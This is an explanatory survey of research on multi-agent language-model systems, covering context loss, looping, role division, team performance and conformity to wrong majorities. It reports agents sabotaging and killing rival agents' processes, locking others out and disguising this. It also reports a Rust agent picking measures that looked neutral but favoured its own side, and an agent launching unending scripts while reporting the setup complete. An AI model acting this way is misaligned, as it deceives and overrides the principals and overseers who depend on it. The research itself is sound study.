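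A shared thread offers some protection, because posted messages stay on the server after an agent has lost them from its context. But the agent has to go back and reread them, and it has little reason to if it doesn't know what is missing. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agent where to find it, scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research task fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

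### Conversations that nobody ends

Meetings end partly because people get tired, hungry or bored. Nothing similar builds up in a model, whose weights are the same after a million tokens as before the first. The hours an agent has worked can affect its output only through the text in its context, so groups of agents can keep up a steady pace. When Anthropic set 45 agents to search for security flaws, they kept finding them at a roughly constant rate, and the agents running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 over 27 million tokens.

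The drawback is that a pointless exchange has no natural end. Shapira and colleagues tried to start one by telling Ash and Flux to answer each other's every message with a thought and a follow-up question. According to the February 2026 preprint, the exchange went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, but according to the later web version, it lasted about an hour, until the agents stopped the scheduled jobs that kept it going. The web version links to the message logs, so its figure is probably more reliable. Either way, the exchange used few tokens, since 60,000 is about what the agents in a single twenty-message thread have to read.

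Other parts of the same study suggest that agents fall into endless conversation less easily than one might fear. The researchers got the idea of endless conversation from an apparent infinite loop that led an alarmed owner to shut Flux down, but a user had been prompting the agents every few messages. When someone asked Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, it stopped after about three minutes. The programs that agents start are a more persistent problem. Asked for a slightly different kind of monitoring, Ash launched two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. The flood of job requests in Anthropic's queue experiment also came from background programs.

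An agent may also be unable to leave a conversation. Ash had no way to mute the channel. Under pressure from the researcher who wanted the names erased, it announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it replied whenever someone new addressed it.

Quarrels between agents can also last for hours. In Anthropic's experiment with three agents rewriting one program in three languages, some agents wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed their rivals' processes. Most runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, dozens of each model's 120 runs were still unsettled when they ended after four hours. In some runs an agent gave up and refused to escalate further, so agents can stop without being tired, but whether they do depends heavily on the model.

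Boredom helps people notice that they are getting nowhere. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied single agents that lack it. They counted a loop whenever an agent repeated an earlier action and got exactly the same result. The small model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks when it could see its full history, and in 57.3% when the software summarised the history at 4,096 tokens. Runs with a loop took 10.5 more actions on average. Stronger models also loop, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its runs with a loop and 12% of those without.

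Much of this repetition happens because the earlier action is no longer in the context. When Chen and colleagues deleted the record of the latest action, Qwen3-8B repeated that action 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was kept. But even with summaries, in a quarter of all runs the agent repeated an action that was still recorded word for word in the context.

### Budgets, resets and long contexts

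Since agents don't tire, designers have to make them stop. They limit the number of rounds, the tokens or the hours, or they watch for repetition. The agent toolkit OpenHands, for example, treats an agent as stuck when the same action has brought the same result four times in a row. Most programmers seem to remember to include some such limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes an automatic scan of 6,549 agent projects that flagged 74 possible loops with no limit. Nearly all of them could exhaust the owner's budget for model calls. However, the scan examined only code, so it would miss a loop that arises only from what two agents write to each other.

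The closest thing models have to fatigue is that they use very long contexts less well. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models and found them less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. In *General Decision Models* (2026), the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 still fell as texts grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and both used evidence in the middle of the text least. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on some tasks with 128,000 tokens of text but failed badly when the questions were harder.

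An agent's decline in a long thread only partly resembles tiredness, because length itself may not be the main cause. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, text length explained only 2–8% of the variation in performance, while the share of the model's attention that stayed on the relevant evidence explained 35–58%. *ProgramDistill* (2026) reports that coding agents did worse as a task required more repairs that depended on one another, even among runs with similar context lengths. A tired person makes more mistakes even on easy work. An agent in a long thread is more like someone working at a desk cluttered with proposals, corrections and withdrawn claims.

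Resetting an agent's context removes the accumulated text at once, and people can't clear their minds this way. Belcak and colleagues kept contexts to roughly 16,000–50,000 tokens by compacting often, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost little or no accuracy. On software tasks, performance did not collapse even when the agent took only one action per context. But frequent resets don't suit every model. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on the research task when Salle and colleagues compacted its context at 160,000 tokens, and about 0.60 when they waited until 260,000 or more. These are also mostly tasks where an agent can find its place again after a reset by looking at its files.

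### What it costs to pass on context

Anthropic says that for agents "transmitting context is about as costly as acting on it", whereas human organisations may spend a long time in meetings before anyone starts work. If explaining a job takes as much work as doing it, there is less reason to discuss it first. Two agents could each attempt the job, and the principal could keep the better result.

Anthropic gives no figures for this, and the ratio of context to work depends on the job. An agent that reads a 200,000-token history to write a 5,000-token repair reads forty times as many tokens as it writes. For a project that takes two million tokens of work, the same history adds 10% to the total. Forks can need less computation than other newcomers because they can reuse the stored computation for their shared past.

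A long context also makes each token the agent writes more expensive. Belcak and colleagues estimate that three open models cost between 3.6 and 7 times as much per token of output with a context of 256,000 tokens as with 16,000. At those rates, a 5,000-token repair by a fork that carries its specialist's full history costs as much as 18,000 to 35,000 tokens of output from a fresh agent. Using a good set of notes instead would be much cheaper, provided that the details they leave out don't matter.

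The remark is most convincing for independent attempts at a job that is easy to check, and less convincing when agents can interfere with one another's work. In the experiment with the three languages, a short exchange about the agents' conflicting instructions would have taken far less time than the hours they spent on sabotage and repair.

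## Dividing the work: assigned and emergent roles

When a job is too large for one agent, several have to split it up, and each must know which part is its own. A role is a stable expectation about who does what. If everyone in a thread expects agent B to run the tests, B is the tester, whether that expectation comes from a prompt, another agent's orders, or B having run the tests the last three times. The other agents then leave the tests alone, so if the expectation is wrong, the tests may not get run.

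### Where roles come from

A designer can write roles into the agents' prompts. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler. Most chose their own tasks, but Carlini put one in charge of merging duplicate code, another of documentation, and another of criticising the design.

An orchestrator can also assign roles during the work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans a search and then creates subagents to search in parallel.

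Roles can also arise in the conversation. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) put 50 agents running GPT-6.1 Sol into Minecraft for three hours and told them to build a thriving civilisation. The agents had a directory of names, a shared computer and private messages. Ada, the agent listed first in the directory, became the leader. Other agents asked it for approval, and it wrote a plan for the settlement. When food ran short, another agent, Ines, kept the list of hungry agents and approved withdrawals from the stores.

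*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) places assigned and emergent roles at two ends of a scale, because agents with assigned roles regularly do things their designers did not plan. Training can also produce roles. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes seven agents that learned to play Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if someone keeps the river clean. Three agents collected nearly 60 apples each, three cleaned and collected none, and one hardly moved. However, each agent had its own set of trained extra weights, a difference that copies of one model don't have.

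### Ten agents and ten tasks

Identical agents with identical instructions will all reason their way to the same task unless something distinguishes them.

Suppose ten agents each choose one of ten tasks at random, without seeing the others' choices. One agent misses a given task with probability 9/10, and all ten miss it with probability (9/10)¹⁰, or about 0.35. On average, the group therefore covers 10 × (1 − 0.35), or about 6.5 tasks, and the other 3.5 agents duplicate work. For *k* agents and *n* tasks, the expected number covered is

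*n* × (1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*k*)

If the designer kept adding agents that chose at random, it would take about 29 of them, on average, to cover all ten tasks.

Choosing tasks at random is a fairly good case, because copies of one model tend to share favourites and so overlap more. If all ten agents pick the same task, they cover only one. If each has a 60% chance of picking the favourite and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine, they cover about 4.3 tasks on average. That 60% matches the share of Anthropic's thirty game-building agents that gave their branch the same name.

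Carlini's agents ran into this problem partway through the project. At first, the compiler failed hundreds of separate tests, and each agent could pick a different one. Then the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, which was in effect one large test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so running sixteen agents brought no benefit.

Agents can still duplicate work even when they can talk to one another. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together and each create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects hit similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

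### Ways to break the tie

The simplest remedy is for an agent to post a claim before it starts work. But in an ordinary thread, two agents can post "I'll take the parser" at once, so the software needs to accept one claim and reject the other. Carlini's agents claimed a task by adding a text file named after it to the shared repository. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control program Git made the second choose another. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, by Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), agents raced to create numbered folders, and only one agent could create each folder. That agent then had to declare an approach different from those already claimed. But an agent that stalls after claiming a task keeps all the others off it. Agents can also develop such conventions themselves, as those on the July 2026 message board did with owners and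 vetoes.

Another remedy is to have agents choose in a fixed order. If each of ten agents sees the earlier choices, they can cover all ten tasks, although the tenth has to wait for the other nine. The Minecraft agents used the directory in a similar way. They had no obvious reason to prefer Ada as leader, but every agent saw that name at the top of the list, which made it a focal point.

When several agents choose the same task, random tie-breaking lets one keep it while the others draw again from the tasks that remain. With ten agents and ten tasks, a second draw raises the average number covered from 6.5 to about 8.9. The software should make the draw, because copies of a model that try to choose at random may still favour the same tasks. Carlini used randomness to split up the kernel. GCC, an established compiler, compiled most of the files, and the new compiler handled a random remainder.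 If the kernel then failed to work, the fault lay among those remaining files. This let agents find different bugs in different files.

Finally, a coordinator can assign the tasks. This prevents duplication as long as the coordinator correctly identifies what needs doing, but a mistake in its plan affects all the agents.

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared four such arrangements. Eight agents running GPT-4.1-mini worked on complex business problems, and another language model scored their solutions from 0.25 to 1.

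| Arrangement | What an agent knows when it settles on a role | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | the role that the coordinator assigned | 0.640 |
| Fixed order | the finished work of every agent before it | 0.724 |
| Announced intentions | the role that every agent said it would take | 0.510 |
| Simultaneous choice | the roles that agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

Agents that chose simultaneously duplicated one another's roles. Letting them announce their intentions first hardly helped, possibly because they all read the same announcements and then switched at the same time, again to the same roles. The fixed order also did best when Dochkina used 16 agents and stronger models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it scored 0.875, compared with 0.767 for the coordinator.

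In this comparison, agents in a fixed order may have scored better because they read finished work and could improve on it, rather than because they divided the labour better. The tasks were also synthetic, and Dochkina warns that a model acting as judge may prefer longer answers. The agents' roles were not very stable either. Across the runs, groups of eight made up 5,006 role names, and agents usually took a new one for each task.

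Whether agents do better choosing their own roles seems to depend on the model. In a separate test with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5% higher when agents chose their roles than when the roles were fixed, while GLM-5 scored 9.6% lower. Dochkina concludes that weaker models need rigid structure. Yet GLM-5 did 12% better when agents chose their roles in a fixed order than when a coordinator assigned them, so a fixed speaking order may have been all the structure it needed.

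### What a job title adds

Many designers give each agent a professional title, such as "senior data scientist", but a title alone seems to do little. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026), GPT-4o-mini did about as well on data-analysis tasks with a title as without one. Tying a role to a capability, such as a tool that summarises the dataset, helped only if the role also constrained how the work proceeded. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, but a newer study found something similar.

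*Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) removed the role descriptions from groups that included a planner and an executor. In the first round of a mathematics problem, every agent gave its own final answer at most 12% of the time with roles and at least 85% of the time without them. The increase came mainly from the planner answering instead of planning. Part of it may have been due to the new prompt, which also asked every agent for its current best answer. The roles made agents specialise but did not improve the group's first answer.

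### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, giving them a forum but almost no guidance on dividing the work. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to different parts of the projects' core code. It tested both approaches with Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. The coordinating group found 41 flaws with Opus 4.8 and far more with Mythos Preview. This table gives the Mythos Preview figures.

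| | Coordinating group | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | about 100,000 | about 310,000 |
| Where they searched | wherever they chose | assigned parts of the core code |

Anthropic regards the two methods as comparable when only flaws in the core code are counted. The group found roughly 133 of these, and dividing its whole budget among them gives about 200,000 tokens per flaw. The group appears three times as efficient when all flaws are counted, but about half of those it found were outside the core code, where the independent agents had not been told to look.

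Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the group missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. A company that can afford both methods would have reason to run both.

It is hard to tell how much the forum contributed, because the agents in the group could both communicate and look wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, while the independent agents could do neither. Running 45 agents with the same freedom but no forum would separate the two effects. The agents in the group specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which suggests that some division of labour emerged, but each could also have specialised by repeating what had worked for it before.

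### Groups that built a game

In the search for flaws, an agent that missed something did not delay the others. Software projects are harder to divide because the parts have to work together. Anthropic tested this by giving groups of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable on the web. One version of the prompt told the agents only to form teams and work with one another. Another prescribed the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing. The third named one agent as "CEO" and told the others to take assignments from it.

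The prompts made little difference. Every group produced a bad game that was hard to understand and ran at the wrong speed for people. The experiment is therefore a weak test of roles, because the benefits of better organisation may not show when the agents lack the taste to make a good game however they are organised.

The models differed more in how they worked together. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests, or proposed changes to the common code, that agents had merged by the end. With 80 agents, groups running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

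Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score, the proportion of a file that other agents wrote, averaged over an agent's files and weighted by the agent's own share of each. For example, if an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, and other agents wrote the rest, its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. Because of the weighting, a few small edits to another agent's file hardly raise the score. Only Sonnet 5 combined a relatively high score with a high share of merged changes.

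Owning a file is a kind of role, and an effective way to avoid conflict. Human programmers also divide code this way. But nobody may take responsibility for how the files fit together, so a group can merge nearly every change and still produce an unplayable game.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Assigned roles can also clash. In an Anthropic experiment, three agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and only one version could replace the original. The agents didn't know about one another at first, and each soon took the others' work for deliberate obstruction. They interfered with one another's programs and access to the machine, and some disguised what they were doing. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model and sorted them by outcome.

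| Ending | What counted |
|---|---|
| Force | one agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | all but one agent refused to take any further part |
| Truce | all the agents agreed on a resolution, such as standing down |
| No settlement | the conflict was still going on after four hours |

Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all, whereas nearly all those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. But the categories record only the final state, and a more capable model can do damage faster before it reconsiders. In some runs, agents on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 first won by force, then restored the others' access and made peace.

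In many successful truces, the agents recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions, apologised in notes left with the code, removed their harmful programs and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, considered which measures would look neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up on their users' requests.

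A truce like this ends the sabotage, but two of the three principals lost without being consulted. A posted claim would have exposed the clash early, but none of the tie-breaking methods could have settled it properly, because only the principals could decide which language they wanted.

Most of the models in these experiments now have successors. Sonnet 5 followed Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 5, which Park and colleagues used to analyse their agents' logs, followed Opus 4.6 and 4.8. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are also out of date, since Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 as the successor to Mythos 5.1 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The ending varied so much between models only months apart that the older rates are a poor guide to what current agents would do.

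### When a team beats one agent

Even a well-organised team may do worse than one agent with the same resources. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in a single agent's context, and *M* the messages that members of a team would pass on after reading *C*. The messages are computed from *C*, so they can't contain more information about the answer:

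I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An agent that has *C* could write the messages itself and then do whatever the team would have done with them, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the team's.

Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several facts in sequence, giving a single agent and various teams the same number of tokens for reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions, a debating pair 38.0%, and a chain of agents 37.6%. With 100 tokens, teams did better than the single agent, but neither had enough tokens to reason usefully.

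The theorem assumes that the single agent uses its whole context perfectly. Tran and Kiela note that a team may catch up when a long or noisy context makes relevant facts hard to use. The theorem also assumes a fixed context. If agents open different files or run different experiments, together they may learn things that no single context contains.

Whether a team helps also depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same tools, prompts and total computation. On financial analysis, which divides into separate parts, a team with an orchestrator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. This gain is relative, so a score of 30% would become about 54%. On web research, agents that communicated as peers scored 9.2% higher. On a planning task in which each step depended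 on the last, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent scored above about 45%, because there was less room for improvement to offset the overhead of coordinating. This rule is rough, since their statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in performance, though it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. By their measure, errors grew 4.4-fold in teams with an orchestrator that checked the work, compared with 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately.

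A high team score doesn't prove that the agents divided the work. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* tests this by running each agent alone. Two agents trained on one Overcooked kitchen earned a high reward together, but one still delivered four meals alone and the other delivered two, so each had learned the whole job. In a kitchen where neither agent could reach everything it needed, the agents averaged 7.57 deliveries together and none alone.

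The strongest evidence for teams comes from Park and colleagues, who had identical agents play ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The agents had no assigned roles and no orchestrator. Teams of three communicating agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 4.6% of the games on average, about as many as the best of 13 independent agents. Teams of five solved 8.0%, matching the best of 33 independent agents. Nearly all the benefit came from a few of the 25 games. In one of them, a single agent failed in all 64 attempts, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. A single agent with the whole team's budget did far worse on that game than the team.

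In another experiment, agents had to pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. In the best run, they built on one another's work. One agent proposed putting each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its program was slow. A second rebuilt the method from the first agent's message, without reading its code, and made a thorough search fast enough to use. A third extended the rule to count the walls of the box. Their score of 0.945 beat the best of 60 single-agent runs, which reached 0.883. Nobody had assigned these contributions, and the agents could not have planned them in advance, because each depended on what the previous agent had found.

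Park and colleagues found two conditions for such gains. Agents need enough budget to explore on their own, because coordination takes effort at the start. Five agents sharing one agent's budget did worse than a single agent with the same budget. Agents also need a reliable measure of progress, such as a score, so that they adopt another agent's idea only if it works. On a set of command-line tasks without such a measure, two communicating agents did no better than the better of two independent agents.

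Better models can make a team unnecessary. Park and colleagues mention that GPT-6 Astra now succeeds easily on ARC-AGI-3, where five communicating Sonnet 4.6 agents solved one game in twelve. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that teams help less as the single agent improves, although harder tasks can restore the team's advantage.

### From dozens of agents to a thousand

Writing a large proof is one such task. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers that Andrew Wiles first proved in 1995. Dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Their early attempts had failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively.

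They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped build. The platform keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements its proof depends on. The graph also shows which tasks are ready to start, so agents don't have to reconstruct the plan from a long conversation. A list shows which tasks other agents have claimed.

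*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a second run that did not use this platform and had no researcher directing the work. Anthropic gave 1,000 agents a list of 60 statements to prove and made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded finished work in a database that they could all write to at once. They finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

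Some of the obstacles were ordinary computing problems. When 100 agents shared one machine, the machine ran short of memory, disk space or processing power in more than half of the runs, so Anthropic gave each of the 1,000 agents its own machine. The software also reminded the lead 19 times how much time remained, and each time encouraged it to continue.

We can't tell from the two runs how much a larger team or a lead agent helped, because the second team also ran on a newer model and started with 47 proved results from the first, as well as a list of intermediate milestones. Proofs also suit large teams unusually well because they divide into separate statements. Lean checks each one, so an agent can build on another agent's result without rereading its proof. The agents that built the fantasy game had no comparable way to check whether another agent's quest was fun.

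## Conformity: adopting the majority's answer

An agent conforms when it drops its private answer for its peers' answer just because they are the majority. The proof assistant Lean can check whether another agent's proof is right, but most shared threads have no such check. An agent that disagrees with its peers must then decide how much weight to give to the number of peers who agree.

In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two ways a group can lead someone to adopt the majority's answer. Under informational influence, people treat others' answers as evidence and come to believe the majority's answer. Under normative influence, they want to fit in, and may go along in public while privately keeping their old answer. Persuasion is different from both. If one peer posts a failing test, it is an equally good reason to switch whether or not anyone else agrees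 with that peer.

Nobody knows whether a language model has anything like a wish to fit in. For agents, the two terms describe only whether an agent keeps its new answer when it responds in private.

### When to follow the majority

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely to be right before anyone answers. An agent privately answers A, and its three peers all answer B. Each of the four agents is right 70% of the time.

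If all four judge independently, there are two ways to get this pattern. Either B is right, so that the agent erred and three peers did not, or A is right and all three peers erred:

B right: 0.3 × 0.7³ = 0.1029

A right: 0.7 × 0.3³ = 0.0189

The probability of B is 0.1029 / (0.1029 + 0.0189), or about 84%, so the agent should switch to B even though nobody has given it a reason to.

Now suppose that one peer judged the question and the other two repeated its answer. The thread looks the same, but it contains one judgment on each side. The two products become 0.3 × 0.7 and 0.7 × 0.3, so B has a probability of 50% and the agent has no reason to switch. In general, when *k* independent peers all disagree with an agent and everyone is right with probability *p*, the odds in favour of the peers' answer are

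(*p*/(1 − *p*))^(*k* − 1)

The agent's own evidence matters too. If it had run the code and was right 99% of the time on such questions, the probability of B would be only 11%, even if three independent peers chose it. The majority is more likely to be right when there are more options, because independent peers seldom choose the same wrong one. With four options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the earlier 84% probability for B rises to 97%. But models often choose the same wrong option, and copies of one model make such similar errors that agreement among three of them is little more evidence than one answer.

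An agent that never conformed would therefore be a poor collaborator. Most experiments can't show this because they test only wrong majorities, so every switch to the majority's answer is a mistake.

### Asch's experiment and BenchForm

In the early 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each participant sat with seven to nine others, who were secretly working for Asch and answered first. On some trials they all gave the same wrong answer. Participants repeated it on about 32% of those trials, although the right answer was easy to see. When one of the others gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5%. Dominic Abrams and colleagues later found that people conformed 58% of the time to a wrong majority from their own group, and 8% to one from another group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) uses these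 rates as the human baseline for its tests of models.

Experimenters can run much the same test on a model by writing the other participants' answers into its context. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced an early large version, BenchForm, built from 3,299 multiple-choice questions about reasoning and language. Six scripted peers answer before the model does. Two of the five protocols first show the model several earlier rounds of discussion. The last column gives the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, averaged over the largest models of five series.

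| Protocol | Peers in earlier rounds | Peers in the final round | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | none | none | baseline |
| Correct Guidance | none | right | not applicable |
| Wrong Guidance | none | wrong | 23.5% |
| Trust | right | wrong | 31.3% |
| Doubt | wrong | right | 47.2% |

Peers with a good record were more persuasive, which is reasonable because a record is evidence. The Doubt rate is harder to interpret because it shows distrust, or confusion caused by the earlier rounds. Weng and colleagues call it a conformity rate, but a model that gives up a correct answer under this protocol has moved away from a majority that was right.

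Larger models generally kept more of their correct answers. Qwen2-7B kept 19.6% under both Trust and Doubt, and Qwen2-72B kept 57.6%. When asked about their switches, Llama3-70B admitted that the others had influenced it in 160 of 254 cases, while Qwen2-72B did so in only 7 of 260. These models are now old. BenchForm also counts every loss of a correct answer, including a switch to an option that no peer chose.

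### Twelve models against seven wrong peers

Soffer and colleagues used a narrower measure, counting only switches from a correct answer to the majority's wrong one. They tested 12 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks that included science questions, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's line-matching test. Each model first answered alone. If it was right, the researchers asked again in a fresh context, where seven participants had already given the same wrong answer.

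The models switched 13.3% of the time on average. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, switched 40.8% of the time, and no other model exceeded 16.9%. Without Llama-3.2-3B, the average is about 10.8%.

This doesn't show that models are more independent than people, because the rate depends heavily on the questions. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models against four peers that gave wrong answers. The models gave up 22.8% of their correct answers on broad general knowledge, 54.8% on hard science and 71.0% on factual recall without answer options. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model has good reason to abandon. But even when a model had kept its correct answer against one wrong peer, four wrong peers overturned 14.7% of those answers on general knowledge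 and 34.4% on science.

Soffer and colleagues also told the models which participants belonged to their own group. In one version the groups were arbitrary labels, "Blue" and "Green". In the others they were AI systems and humans, or the model's own family and GPT models. Averaged over the three versions, conformity rose to 16.7% when the wrong majority came from the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when it came from the other group. The effect has the same direction as in humans but is much smaller. Conformity fell most, to 4.2%, when the majority came from the other colour group. It hardly fell when the outsiders were human, perhaps because the models already assume that unlabelled participants are human.

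### The odd effect of an ally

In Asch's experiment, most participants stopped conforming when one other person gave the right answer. In a test without group labels, Soffer and colleagues replaced one of the seven wrong peers with a correct one, and average conformity barely changed, from 13.3% to 14.1%. Five of the 12 models conformed more. The four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed less, by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. Smaller models mostly kept giving the wrong answer until the correct peers were close to a majority.

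Hussain and Nielbo, who tested models with at least 14 billion parameters, found a clearer benefit from dissent. On general knowledge, conformity was 15.3% with one correct dissenter, compared with 22.8% without one. A dissenter who gave a different wrong answer helped little, so the dissenter's answer seems to matter more than the break in unanimity.

With group labels, the ally could make matters worse:

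| Wrong majority | No ally | Correct ally from the model's own group | Correct ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

The ally made little difference when it belonged to the same group as the majority. When they belonged to different groups, the model leaned further toward its own group's answer, possibly because the group labels then matched the split in answers. If six Blues answer C and one Green answers B, C looks like the Blue answer, which is less clear if the dissenter is also Blue.

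The models conformed 17.4% of the time against a unanimous wrong majority of AI participants, and 20.0% of the time when one participant labelled as human gave the right answer. The difference is small, and the models had to answer without any reasoning, but a human's objection should have made them conform less. The result could matter when people and agents review work together.

### What a change of answer consists of

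An agent may also change its answer simply because it is asked again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated this effect from the influence of peers. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions alone, which produced 1,040 usable questions on which they disagreed. Every agent then answered each of these questions again (5,200 cases) under three separate conditions: with a request to reconsider but no peers, with the peers' answers, and with the peers' answers and reasoning.

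| What the agent did | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer without seeing any peer | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Held when alone, but adopted a peer's answer on seeing the answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Held under both of those conditions, but adopted a peer's answer on seeing the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |
| Other patterns | 143 | 2.8% |

Hao and colleagues call the second row strict conformity. It covers 29.3% of the agents that kept their answer when alone. When agents saw their peers' answers, 2,436 changed their own, but only 39.4% of those changes were strict conformity. More than half of the 2,436 had also changed their answer with no peer present. Counting every change as conformity would have given about two and a half times the strict count.

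Earlier rates therefore need a control, but no single correction factor fits them all. Hao and colleagues studied questions on which the agents already disagreed, where answers are least stable. Across a full set of hard science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. On disagreement questions like those in the table, without peers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. BenchForm's rates must include some changes that peers did not cause. The 13.3% that Soffer and colleagues measured is less affected, because they counted only switches to the majority's answer.

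Even strict conformity is broader than its name suggests, since it includes agents that adopted a single peer's answer against the majority. It also includes useful changes. Of the 960 agents, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 went from right to wrong, and the other 316 switched from one wrong answer to another. Whether an agent ended up right depended mostly on its peers' answers. When the researchers controlled the answers of four peers, 14.0% of the agents that started out wrong ended up right with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

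Agents may not even need peers to produce what looks like conformity. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, gave six small open models a question, recorded their answer, inserted six lines endorsing a wrong option, and asked again. The share of correct answers lost depended on how the lines began:

| Inserted text | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check, with no answer | 10.3% |
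| "The answer is B", with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same line from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The same line from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Lines endorsing an option that didn't exist had little effect, so the models were not just reacting to extra text. A model can't be following a majority of speakers when the statements are unsigned, though it may still treat them as evidence. Hu and Qu also found that repeating one line could sway a model more than attributing the answer to several different people. In a shared thread, an agent that posts its claim six times might have as much influence as six agents. But the models had at most 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at telling repetition from agreement.

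### How current models respond

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent commercial models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled in the blank in a sentence 100 times, to show which words it favoured and how often it used each. It then chose from its favourite word, an alternative and two unsuitable fillers, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all chosen the alternative.

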